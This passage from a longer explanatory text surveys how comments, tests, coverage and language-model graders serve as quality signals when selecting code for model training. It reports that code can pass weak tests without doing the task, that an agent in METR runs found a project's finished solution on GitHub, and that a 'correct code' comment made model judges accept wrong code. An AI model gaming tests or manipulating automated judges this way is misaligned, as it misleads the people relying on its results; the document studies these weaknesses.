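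Outdated comments also tend to precede bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) compared commits that introduced bugs in Apache projects with an equal number that did not, using GPT-3.5 to check whether changes in the seven days before each commit had left comments out of date. Changes that left a comment out of date were about 1.5 times as likely to be followed by a bug-introducing commit. The association was weaker over fourteen days. An outdated comment may mislead the next programmer, or haste may cause both the outdated comment and the bug.

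A filter that counts comments gives an outdated comment the same credit as an accurate one, though the outdated comment may be worse for a model than no comment. *Inside Out* (2025) describes an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which models wrote unit tests, which check individual functions. Incorrect comments made the models' work substantially worse, while missing or incomplete ones had relatively little effect.

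### Selecting documented files

The SantaCoder team (Ben Allal and colleagues) tested a comment filter as well as the star filter, using the same data and model architecture. They assumed that good code should be well documented, and measured comments and docstrings as a share of each file's characters. They removed files where that share was below 1 per cent or above 80 per cent.

The filter removed about 20 per cent of the data by volume, ranging from 13 per cent of the Python to 30 per cent of the JavaScript. Most of the removed data fell below the lower limit. About a fifth of the Python and Java files and 45 per cent of the JavaScript files had no comments. Files above the upper limit made up only 2 per cent of the data, and the team found them to be of poor quality, which is a case of extremal failure.

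HumanEval scores rose by 0 to 2 points, depending on the language, and MBPP scores fell in some cases for Java. Two points on HumanEval is about three problems, and each filter had only one training run, so chance could account for the whole effect. BigCode still kept the filter for the final SantaCoder model. The result suggests that requiring a minimum of documentation does little harm, unlike requiring five stars. It isn't evidence that more documentation is better, because the filter accepted files with 2 per cent comments as well as files with 40 per cent.

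Any real gain may also have come from HumanEval's format, in which the function follows a docstring. Files without comments contain no examples of that pattern, even when their code is correct.

### What a comment adds to training

If comments matter only as a signal, adding them to existing training code should have no effect on the correctness of a model's output, because the code itself stays the same. But the model also learns from the text of the comments. From a bare function, it learns which code tends to follow other code. When the function has an accurate description above it, the model also learns to match code to requests, which is mostly what users need it to do.

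Documentation can make any code easier for a model to learn from, including code with mistakes, as the two median functions show. Nothing in the correct function, `m`, connects it to the word "median", so a model can learn little from it about how to respond when someone asks for a median. A docstring would supply that connection. The incorrect function already has a docstring, so a model can easily learn from it to answer the same request incorrectly.

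Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, directly tested the effect of adding comments. They used 4,394 examples annotated by GPT-4 to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model, to write comments, then ran it on 12.8 million Python files. Software copied each line of the original code into the output, so the model could insert comments but not alter the program. The model could also reject a file as not worth annotating, and only about half the files received new comments. These are the "selected" files in the table.

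The researchers further trained several copies of Llama 2 and Code Llama on different versions of the collection, each for 40 billion tokens. The scores are pass@1 percentages.

| Model | Training files | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | All, with comments stripped out | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 2 | All, with original comments | 17.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 | All, with new comments in the selected files | 23.2 | 29.2 |
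| Code Llama | All, with original comments | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| Code Llama | Selected files, with original comments | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Code Llama | All, with new comments in the selected files | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| Code Llama | Selected files, with new comments | 39.0 | 43.0 |

The Code Llama rows separate the effect of selecting files from the effect of adding comments better than any other experiment here. Selecting files raised the HumanEval score by two problems out of 164, and writing new comments in those same files raised it by another nine. The second gain is the strongest evidence that documentation can improve functional results, because the code in the two sets was the same and a filter could not have produced the gain.

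However, the gain was not consistent. Code Llama's MBPP score fell slightly, and the commented files did not improve its HumanEval score when the rejected files stayed in the mixture, although that mixture helped Llama 2 a great deal. Llama 2's advantage also disappeared when it had ten attempts at each problem. It then solved 38.8 per cent of HumanEval with the new comments and 39.1 per cent with the original ones. The new comments apparently made the model's first answer more likely to be correct without increasing the range of problems it could solve.

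The results changed again after further training on instructions. The Code Llama model trained on new comments then scored 65.9 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 66.5 for the model trained on the original files, but it scored higher on MBPP, by 58.6 to 55.8. Instruction data also pairs requests with code, so models may learn some of the same things from it as from comments.

Part of the benefit may come from the skill of the model that wrote the comments. Code Llama is a stronger programmer than Llama 2, and its comments could pass on some of that ability. This explanation works less well for Code Llama, which learned from comments by a version of the same model, though that version had trained on GPT-4's examples. Accuracy may also matter. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) reports that model-written comments matched the code more closely than the human comments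 in its data, and that human raters found them more useful. But models still invent details. Song and colleagues print a failed attempt in which a model, asked to annotate a short program that hands out sweets to prisoners, described the prisoners as waiting to be executed.

### Clearer names and smaller functions

SwallowCode's rewriting changed names, documentation, structure and possibly correctness at once. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made their changes one at a time and tried to hold correctness fixed. They had GPT-3.5 rename the variables in solutions to competition problems, then split each program into small functions with descriptive names, and finally add a plan in plain English at the top. After each change to the code, they ran the problem's tests and discarded any rewrite that failed. In the CodeContests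 collection, 94 per cent of 98,582 programs still passed after the renaming and splitting.

They trained Code Llama on each version. The scores below are pass@1 percentages for the two APPS sets and pass@10 percentages for CodeContests, which is much harder.

| Training programs | APPS introductory | APPS interview | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Clearer names | 19.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
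| Clearer names and small functions | 22.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| The same, with a plan | 22.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

Renaming alone made little difference. Splitting the programs up helped on all three sets. On the introductory problems, the total gain was four points, or about 28 of 702 problems. Training on 15 per cent of the restructured programs worked about as well as training on all the originals. Restructuring also helped without any training. Code Llama solved 14.2 per cent of the introductory problems with two original solutions in its prompt, and 17.5 per cent with restructured versions of the same two. Codex had written worse code after buggy examples, but here both sets of examples had passed their tests.

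Reuse may explain why better structure helped more than better names. Many of the new functions did standard jobs such as searching a graph or finding a greatest common divisor, and the most frequent ones each occurred in about 3 to 8 per cent of the problems. A model can learn such a function once and use it in many solutions, whereas the original programs mixed the same logic in with other code. The restructuring therefore changed more than the programs' appearance, even though it was meant to preserve their behaviour.

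It is less certain that correctness stayed the same for APPS, where most of the training problems had only about one test each, so GPT-3.5 could have fixed or introduced errors without anyone noticing. The check was much stricter for CodeContests, which had a median of 200 tests per problem, and the gain there was about one point on 165 problems.

Models can rely on names even though renaming in training has only a small effect. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested models on programs whose local variables had been renamed without changing behaviour, and found that they relied on informative names in a way that conflicts with treating the two versions as the same program. The effect in training may be small because a model can recover much of the information in a clear name from the problem statement and the rest of the code.

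The plans gave no further improvement over restructuring alone, apparently because the trained model wrote poor ones. On 109 CodeContests problems, it solved 15.4 per cent within 100 attempts with its own plans, while a model given plans taken from working solutions solved 28.1 per cent.

### Whether the comment is right

More recent experiments also find that the content of a comment matters more than its presence. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 88 models on the LiveCodeBench problems and found no reliable link between how much a model comments and how often its code works. One model scored 81.0 per cent with comments making up 0.1 per cent of its output, while another scored 81.5 per cent with comments making up 71.4 per cent.

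The researchers then put comments from three strong models at the start of four weaker models' answers. Comments from solutions that had passed their tests raised the weaker models' pass rates by 17.2 points on average, while comments written for a different problem lowered them by 20.8 points. In the most careful comparison, another model changed one step of a correct comment but kept its length and tone the same. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6 per cent of these problems with no added comment, 70.8 per cent with the correct one and 48.2 per cent with the altered one. A correct comment gives away part of the solution, so the gain shows the value of being told the right method. The altered comment did not help, even though its length and tone were the same.

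These tests concern generation, but a study of bug-fixing connects generation to training. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) trained models with and without comments in the data and tested them under both conditions. Models did best when both the training data and the test had comments. When the test had none, models trained with comments did slightly worse than models trained without them. This is consistent with models learning to use the information in comments, rather than learning better code from commented files.

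It also limits what a user can gain by asking for well-documented code. Pan and colleagues gave 14 models nine instructions about commenting, which the models generally followed. Among the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly under any of the instructions, by 4.4 points, about a quarter of what it gained from another model's correct comments. Among the other models, the same instruction could help one and harm another. Asking for an explanatory block of comments at the top raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 64.3 to 70.4 per cent and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 69.1 to 55.4 per cent.

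## Tests: their presence, their coverage and their results

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Test results therefore depend on what the code does, unlike stars, lint or comments. A comment, for example, can describe the right method while the code below it does something else. Developers also use signals such as whether a project has a test file and how much of the code its tests run, which are easier to collect than test results but weaker evidence of correctness.

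### What each test signal adds

The tidy median function from the opening example returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], when the answer is 2.5. It could easily come with this test:

```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The `assert` line raises an error unless the two sides are equal. The function sorts [3, 1, 2] and returns the middle value, 2, so the test passes. The test also runs the only line of code in the function's body, so its coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, is 100 per cent. A developer who selected code for having tests, for high coverage or for passing its own tests would keep this function in all three cases, even though it is wrong.

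| Signal | What it adds | How the wrong median can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A test file exists | Somebody meant to test something | The file may test other functions, or its tests may fail |
| Tests run much of the code | The tests reach this function | The list [3, 1, 2] runs every line without exposing the error |
| Tests pass | The output matches what the test's author expected | The author may have tried only odd lengths, or expected the wrong answer |
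| Independently written tests pass | The output also fits somebody else's reading of the task | The other person may not try an even length either |

Independent tests matter because programmers often write the tests for their own functions and can repeat the same mistake in both. A programmer who thinks the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle values might add `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`. The wrong function would pass that test, and a correct one would fail it. Someone writing the test from the definition of a median would expect 2.5.

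Even good independent tests miss some bugs. The untidy function handles four ordinary numbers correctly, but few testers would think to try [1e308, 1.5e308], for which it returns infinity because the sum is too large for a Python float.

### Projects that have test files

Kochhar, Bissyandé and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Adoption of Software Testing in Open Source Projects*, looked for tests in 20,817 GitHub projects with more than 500 lines of code. They counted any file with "test" in its name as a test file, which would include a file called `latest.py`. About 62 per cent of the projects had at least one such file, and nearly half of those had fewer than ten.

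Projects with tests were much larger, averaging 107,096 lines compared with 5,605 for projects without tests. A few very large projects raise the first average; the medians were 3,549 lines with tests and 1,353 without. A filter requiring a test file would remove 38 per cent of the projects but, judging by these averages, only about 3 per cent of the code. Like the star filter, it could still remove small projects whose code resembles HumanEval's problems.

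Among the 1,081 projects that labelled bug reports as such, those with more test files tended to have slightly more reported bugs (rank correlation 0.181). Kochhar and colleagues did not adjust this figure for project size, and larger projects tend to have more test files and more bugs. Projects with tests also had more people reporting problems, with a median of five against three for projects without tests. As with stars, the number of reported bugs partly reflects how many people are looking at a project.

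### Coverage and the bugs that tests catch

Measuring coverage requires running the tests, which takes more work than searching for file names. Researchers plant bugs to find out whether high coverage indicates good tests. In mutation testing, software makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails.

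For instance, changing `// 2` to `// 3` in the tidy median function produces a mutant, a version with a planted bug. The test with [3, 1, 2] covers the whole function but still passes, because `3 // 2` and `3 // 3` both give position 1.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how coverage relates to test suite effectiveness in five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from those written by each program's developers, with 1,000 sets at each of several sizes between 3 and 3,000 tests. They ignored mutants that the developers' full set of tests missed, so the scores compare each random set with the full set, not with perfect testing.

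When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled test sets of all sizes, coverage and the share of mutants caught had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair. But a larger set of tests usually covers more code and catches more mutants, whichever tests it contains. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate, though it ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for the program Apache POI and dropped to about zero for Joda Time. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions, were no more informative than counting lines. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal neglected code but that high coverage is a poor target.

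A study at the same conference reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014) compared 250 Java projects using their existing tests. The share of statements that a project's tests executed strongly predicted the share of mutants they caught, and adding the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a paper about the disagreement, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that comparing test sets of equal size is misleading. Programmers write tests for a new feature, a recent bug or a neglected part of the code, not to reach a set number. Because coverage and size rise together, holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection, so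 the weaker correlation cannot show that size was the real cause.

Someone choosing training data compares different projects, each with the tests it happens to have, which is the situation Gopinath and colleagues studied. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a test suite is thorough because it is large, and coverage is a reasonable guide to the quality of the tests. Good tests don't guarantee good code, however, since they may have exposed bugs that nobody has fixed.

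### Coverage and later bugs

In *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (2017), Kochhar, Lo and colleagues compared test coverage with the bugs that users and developers reported after release. They ran the tests of 100 Java projects with public bug trackers and recorded the share of lines and branches executed. Average coverage was 38 per cent.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
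|---|---|---|
| Coverage and bugs, by project | −0.059 | No |
| Coverage and bugs per line of code, by project | 0.157 | No |
| Coverage divided by complexity, and bugs, by project | −0.359 | Yes |
| Coverage and bugs per line of code, by file | −0.023 | Yes |

The correlation of −0.359 between coverage divided by complexity and the number of bugs probably reflects project size rather than a benefit of coverage. Large projects have more bugs, and their high complexity lowers this ratio. When Kochhar and colleagues counted bugs per line instead, the correlation became slightly positive and was no longer statistically significant.

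The correlation for single files is close to zero, but that can hide a useful difference in risk when bugs are rare, as with the lint warnings in Apache classes. Even in the worst band of coverage, files averaged only 0.031 bugs each. Suppose that 2.9 per cent of poorly covered files had a bug, compared with 2.2 per cent of an equal number of well-covered ones. About a quarter fewer of the well-covered files would have a bug, yet the correlation would be only about −0.022.

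In *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density*, Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017) did find a difference between covered and uncovered code in one program, SAP HANA, a commercial database with several million lines of code. If coverage were unrelated to bugs and tests ran, say, 60 per cent of the lines, about 60 per cent of later bug fixes should be in those lines. They compared the expected and actual shares for 72 periods within a year, using 16,215 fixes, and found fewer fixes than expected in covered code in 70 of the periods.

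The reduction was modest, but their method probably understates it. They counted a fix as covered if any part of it touched covered code, and they also counted unclear cases as covered. Their study avoids a weakness of comparisons between projects, since one company's developers and users reported all the bugs under the same rules. But it can't prove that the tests prevented bugs. Code that handles rare errors is hard to test and easy to get wrong, so it may have low coverage and many bugs without one causing the other.

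Even in this favourable case, tests had clearly run at least part of the code that later needed fixing in 51 per cent of the fixes, and had not caught the bug. Coverage is therefore most useful for selecting training data when combined with test results, because a passing result is no evidence about lines that the tests never reach.

### Training on code that passes its tests

To run the tests of an arbitrary GitHub project, developers must install its libraries and recreate its settings, which is slow and often fails. They can more easily test code that a model has written for training, because they can ask the model for self-contained functions.

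Huang and colleagues, who had rejected filtering by stars for OpenCoder, used tests to filter its training data at two stages. For the last phase of general training, they gave a strong model files that contained algorithms and had it write independent functions, each with test cases. They kept only the functions that passed, which supplied 2.7 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that phase. For later training on instructions, they used a scoring model to choose good code snippets as starting points, and a teacher model wrote several tests for the code in each resulting example. They ran the tests and discarded the examples that failed, leaving about 110,000.

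Tests that a model writes for its own code are not fully independent of that code. A model that gets medians wrong may write a faulty function and then a test that expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. If the model writes the tests with the code in its context, it may also derive the expected answers from the code instead of the task.

Tests written by the model can still be a much better filter than lint. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 generated functions are correct, and that the tests accept 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 630 correct functions and 90 wrong ones, so 87.5 per cent of the selected functions are correct, compared with 73.7 per cent for the lint filter in the earlier example of 1,000 files. Running the same tests again would not remove any of the 90 wrong functions, because the tests miss or share their mistakes.

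Experiments show less precisely how much execution adds to a style filter. Huang and colleagues say that high-quality data in the last phase was crucial, but this data also included ordinary algorithmic files and textbook-style explanations, so its benefit does not show how much the tests contributed. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, test results used as rewards had no consistent advantage over Pylint scores.

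A fair test of the two filters would start with one pool of generated code and select two sets of equal size, one by lint and one by execution, with the same mix of problems in each. The mix matters because filtering by execution favours code that is easy to test. A function that sorts a list passes or fails in a fraction of a second, while code that draws a window or connects to a remote server may be left out of the comparison. A model trained only on tested code could improve on benchmarks made of short functions while seeing less of the code that many programmers write.

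### Passing weak tests

Code can also pass because the tests are weak. EvalPlus, the project that produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, also corrected some incorrect reference solutions. Huang and colleagues report the percentage of problems solved in the original and extended versions by several models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
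| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 88.4 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 71.7 |
| OpenCoder, 8B | 83.5 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| Yi-Coder, 9B | 82.3 | 72.6 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 81.1 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| CodeGemma, 7B | 59.8 | 47.0 | 69.8 | 59.0 |

Every score is lower on HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. Qwen2.5-Coder's score drops by about a twentieth, and CodeGemma's by more than a fifth. The ranking can also change. Yi-Coder is ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on HumanEval and behind it on HumanEval+, though only by a few problems each time. A filter that relied on the original tests would have labelled the solutions that fail only the extended tests as verified code and let them into the training data.

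These programs mostly fail by accident, on an input their tests didn't include. A model rewarded for passing tests can also produce code that passes them without attempting the task. For example, a function that always returns 2 passes the single test with [3, 1, 2]. If the reward depends only on passing, that function gets the same reward as a correct one, so optimisation doesn't favour the correct one.

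Hiding the tests makes this trick difficult, but others remain. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment in which an AI agent worked on real programming tasks without seeing the tests that would judge its work. METR checked the submissions and found none that special-cased the tests. But in several runs the agent found the human programmer's finished solution on GitHub, because the projects were public. Copying it would satisfy the tests without solving the problem. METR excluded those runs, but an automatic reward would have counted them as successes.

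Larger benchmarks have unreliable tests as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from real changes to software projects. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents with a human reviewer judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and teams of experienced engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

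Some tests were too weak, so incomplete fixes could pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1 per cent. Other tests were too strict and rejected working code over details the task had never specified. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70 per cent, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original change from its training data.

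In training, tests that are too weak would reward incomplete work, while overly strict ones would penalise correct solutions and reward guessing what the original programmer happened to do. MBPP similarly penalised models that replaced a required function name with a conventional one.

### What passing tests leaves out

Code that passes good tests may still be unfit for a real project. The 2025 METR experiment tested an agent running on the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the original programmer's tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

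METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of submissions with each fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Lint, formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
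| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in core functionality, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. One column covers only four submissions, so the percentages are very rough, and METR warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The percentages still suggest that selecting code by test results would do little to improve its documentation or its tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

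METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five models. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

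Maintainers may reject human-written patches too, so METR also showed them 47 that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR used that figure as a baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

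The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, errors that the tests had missed. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the newly passing patches fell short on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. Test performance and code quality can therefore improve at different times, and a developer who tracked only test scores would have overestimated the first improvement and underestimated the second.

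METR gave the models one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human contributors normally have, but it made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. None of the models in the study is current, and METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

A merge decision is also a proxy for correctness. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so the decision depends partly on who reviews the code. It can also depend on the exchange with the reviewer. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) find in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that agents' contributions succeed when the agent responds to specific requests and moves toward what the reviewer expects, and that code quality alone does not determine the outcome.

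Still, the maintainers' objections cover much of what lint, comments and the presence of tests are supposed to indicate. This is the best argument for keeping such signals in training and applying them to code that already works. The argument is weaker for automatic versions of these signals, because METR's reviewers read the documentation and judged whether it met the project's standards, which a filter that counts comments cannot do.

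## Quality scores given by language models

People cannot review every file in a training set the way METR's reviewers read patches, so since 2023 developers have asked language models to grade the code. A grade could in principle reflect anything a careful reader would notice, but in practice it depends on what the developers ask the model to look for and how much the code's appearance affects the grade.

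### How model grading works

Running a strong model on all of GitHub would cost too much, so developers have it grade a sample of files. They then train a much smaller model to predict those grades and run it on all the files.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on Microsoft's small code model phi-1, describes an early use of quality scores from a language model. The researchers had more than 35 million pieces of Python code and programming discussion, and GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of them for their educational value to a beginner. An existing code model then turned each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a simple classifier learned to predict the grade from the embedding.

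Stack-Edu, a collection of code in 15 programming languages, uses a more explicit scale. *SmolLM2* (2025) prints the instructions its developers gave the grader, a Llama 3 model. A Python file earns one point for being valid Python, a second for addressing practical concepts, and a third for introducing key ideas in well-structured code with some comments. It earns a fourth if it is self-contained and resembles a school exercise or tutorial, and a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching.

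The wrong median function from the opening example could easily earn four points. It is practical, documented and valid, though only in the sense that Python accepts the code, and it looks like a school exercise. The correct function would probably earn only two, because it has one-letter names and no comments.

The *Seed-Coder* team at ByteDance set out to replace hand-written rules almost entirely. Such rules can conflict and take a lot of work to extend to new languages. Experts also disagree about them and may differ, for example, on whether long comments help a model understand code or dilute it. The team first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw data by about 98 per cent. DeepSeek-V2-Chat then graded 222,066 files in 21 languages, giving each an explanation and a rating from 1 to 10, or 0 if the file was mostly data or settings, had little logic, or came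 from a code generator. The team discarded the explanations and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the ratings. Dropping roughly the lowest-scoring tenth left about a trillion tokens.

Pipelines from 2026 keep this design. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, the developers had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B grade each sample ten times and kept the lowest grade to limit the effect of random variation. This does not remove any bias common to all ten grades. The developers then trained a 3-billion-parameter scorer on the results. They counted grades above 6 as high quality and grades between 2.5 and 6 as medium.

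Developers still use hand-written rules. JD.com's developers apply many before scoring, though they moved the ones that rejected too much code into the scoring stage. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a code collection that went through OpenCoder's filter, which it calls a lightweight model-based assessment, whereas *Seed-Coder* describes OpenCoder's pipeline as having more than 130 hand-written rules. The ByteDance team also still used popularity, taking its data on code changes only from repositories with at least 100 stars.

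### What the rubrics reward

The instructions for *Seed-Coder* list fifteen criteria under four headings.

| Heading | What earns a high grade | Does it concern correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Comments, docstrings, neat formatting, good names | No |
| Modularity | Short functions, each with one clear job | No |
| Clarity | Little repetition, no large blocks of disabled code, no stray debugging output, clear intentions | No |
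| Reusability | No syntax or logical errors, little built-in data, complete functionality, easy reuse | One criterion of four |

Most of the fifteen criteria concern appearance or structure, which a programmer can change without changing what the code does. Only the absence of syntax or logical errors directly concerns correctness, and a parser had already removed files with syntax errors. Neither these criteria nor Stack-Edu's mention security.

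A grader may still give logical errors more weight than one criterion in fifteen implies. The team had such errors in mind, because its paper includes a tidy Python function with several of them. The docstring lists the message to show for each range of temperatures, from "Freezing" to "Very Hot". The code shows "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. Between 11 and 20 degrees it prints "Very Cold" instead of "Cold", and between 31 and 40 it prints both "Normal" and "Hot". The team rightly uses the example to argue that human rules miss such errors, but the example doesn't show that the model's grades catch them.

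The team did notice that presentation affected the grades in another part of the project, where a model graded web pages about code. Documentation and shopping sites consistently scored well because of their standard formatting. Forums scored lower even when their content was valuable, and the team had to correct the imbalance.

The small scorer may miss some of what the large model detects. DeepSeek-V2-Chat could work through a function in its explanation before giving a grade, whereas the scorer must predict a grade directly from the text. On 1,178 test files, its predictions differed from the large model's grades by 0.91 points on average. If a grader weighed all fifteen criteria equally, a logical error would lower a file's grade by about two thirds of a point, less than that average difference.

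The team also compared DeepSeek-V2-Chat's grades with those of GPT-4 Turbo and another DeepSeek model, and found them consistent. This shows that the rubric produces stable grades, but it is little evidence of correctness, since the grades would also agree if all three models graded code higher for having docstrings.

### Pruning guided by corrupted code

Developers can also look for bad code without having a model score it. Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, deliberately damaged working files and observed how the files' embeddings changed. Each damaged file has the same author, topic and style as its original, so those factors cannot explain the change, as they could if the good and bad files came from different projects.

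The researchers damaged code files in four ways. Deleting closing brackets or renaming a variable in only some places breaks the program outright. Reversing a condition, such as changing "equal" to "not equal", or shifting a list position by one usually leaves a program that runs but gives wrong results. A clustering algorithm had grouped the embeddings of the original files into 100 clusters of similar code. Damaged files tended to move into smaller clusters or further from a cluster's centre.

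| Damage | Files that moved to another cluster |
|---|---|
| Variable renamed inconsistently | 89% |
| Closing brackets removed | 77% |
| List position shifted by one | 23% |
| Condition reversed | 2% |

The method therefore detects syntax errors well but logic errors poorly. A reversed condition can make a program do the opposite of what its author intended, yet it hardly changes the embedding. A classifier like phi-1's, which takes only an embedding as input, may have the same weakness. However, phi-1's embeddings came from a different model, and a classifier may detect changes too small to move a file between clusters.

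Yang and colleagues started with 12.6 million Python files, removed the 20% that most resembled damaged code, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. The best version of this filter removed mostly files from small clusters, and the other files it removed came from the edges of clusters.

| Files removed | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| A random fifth | 24.0% | 31.9% |
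| Small clusters only | 23.2% | 35.0% |
| Far from centres only | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Best mixture of the two | 28.0% | 33.0% |

The gain on HumanEval is about five problems, and the model did slightly worse on MBPP. The gain may be largely luck, because the researchers tried four mixtures and chose this one by its benchmark results. The other three scored below the model trained on everything. Increasing the share taken from small clusters from 70 to 80 per cent raised the HumanEval score from 23.8 to 28.0, which is hard to explain except by chance.

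The damaged pairs may be more useful for testing scorers than for pruning. A developer could reverse one condition in each of a thousand good files and check whether a quality scorer's grades fall. If they don't, the scorer isn't responding to that kind of error, even if its rubric covers such errors.

### Edits that change a verdict but not the code's behaviour

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran the opposite test: they changed the appearance of code and left its behaviour alone. They took 200 beginner-level competition problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). Each problem came with one correct and one wrong solution, both by human contestants. The wrong solutions ran but gave wrong answers, so a judge could not reject them just for crashing or failing to compile. The researchers removed all the original comments and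 then applied six edits, one at a time:

- a comment reading "correct code";
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the code;
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it;
- comments describing a different task;
- new variable names, each made of 24 random letters;
- an extra function that the program never uses.

Six models read the task and the code, reasoned step by step, and judged whether the code was correct. The table shows two of the models' results on Python. Accuracy on correct code is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy on wrong code is the share of wrong solutions that it rejected.

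| Edit | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong task described | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |
| Long random names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
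| Unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

Most of the edits made a judge more lenient or stricter with correct and wrong solutions alike. With the comment "correct code", GPT-4o accepted more of the correct solutions, but it also accepted 49.0 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 36.9. The comment had an even larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 83.3 per cent of the correct Python solutions, up from 49.0. Claims of expertise made little difference. Comments about the wrong task made every judge much stricter, though a human reviewer might also be suspicious of a program whose comments describe something else.

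The result for names is odd because random letters make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues investigated it by testing names of 1 to 48 letters with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Compared with the original names, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while longer names made it more lenient, and this leniency grew with length. The names were meaningless, so their meaning cannot explain the effect.

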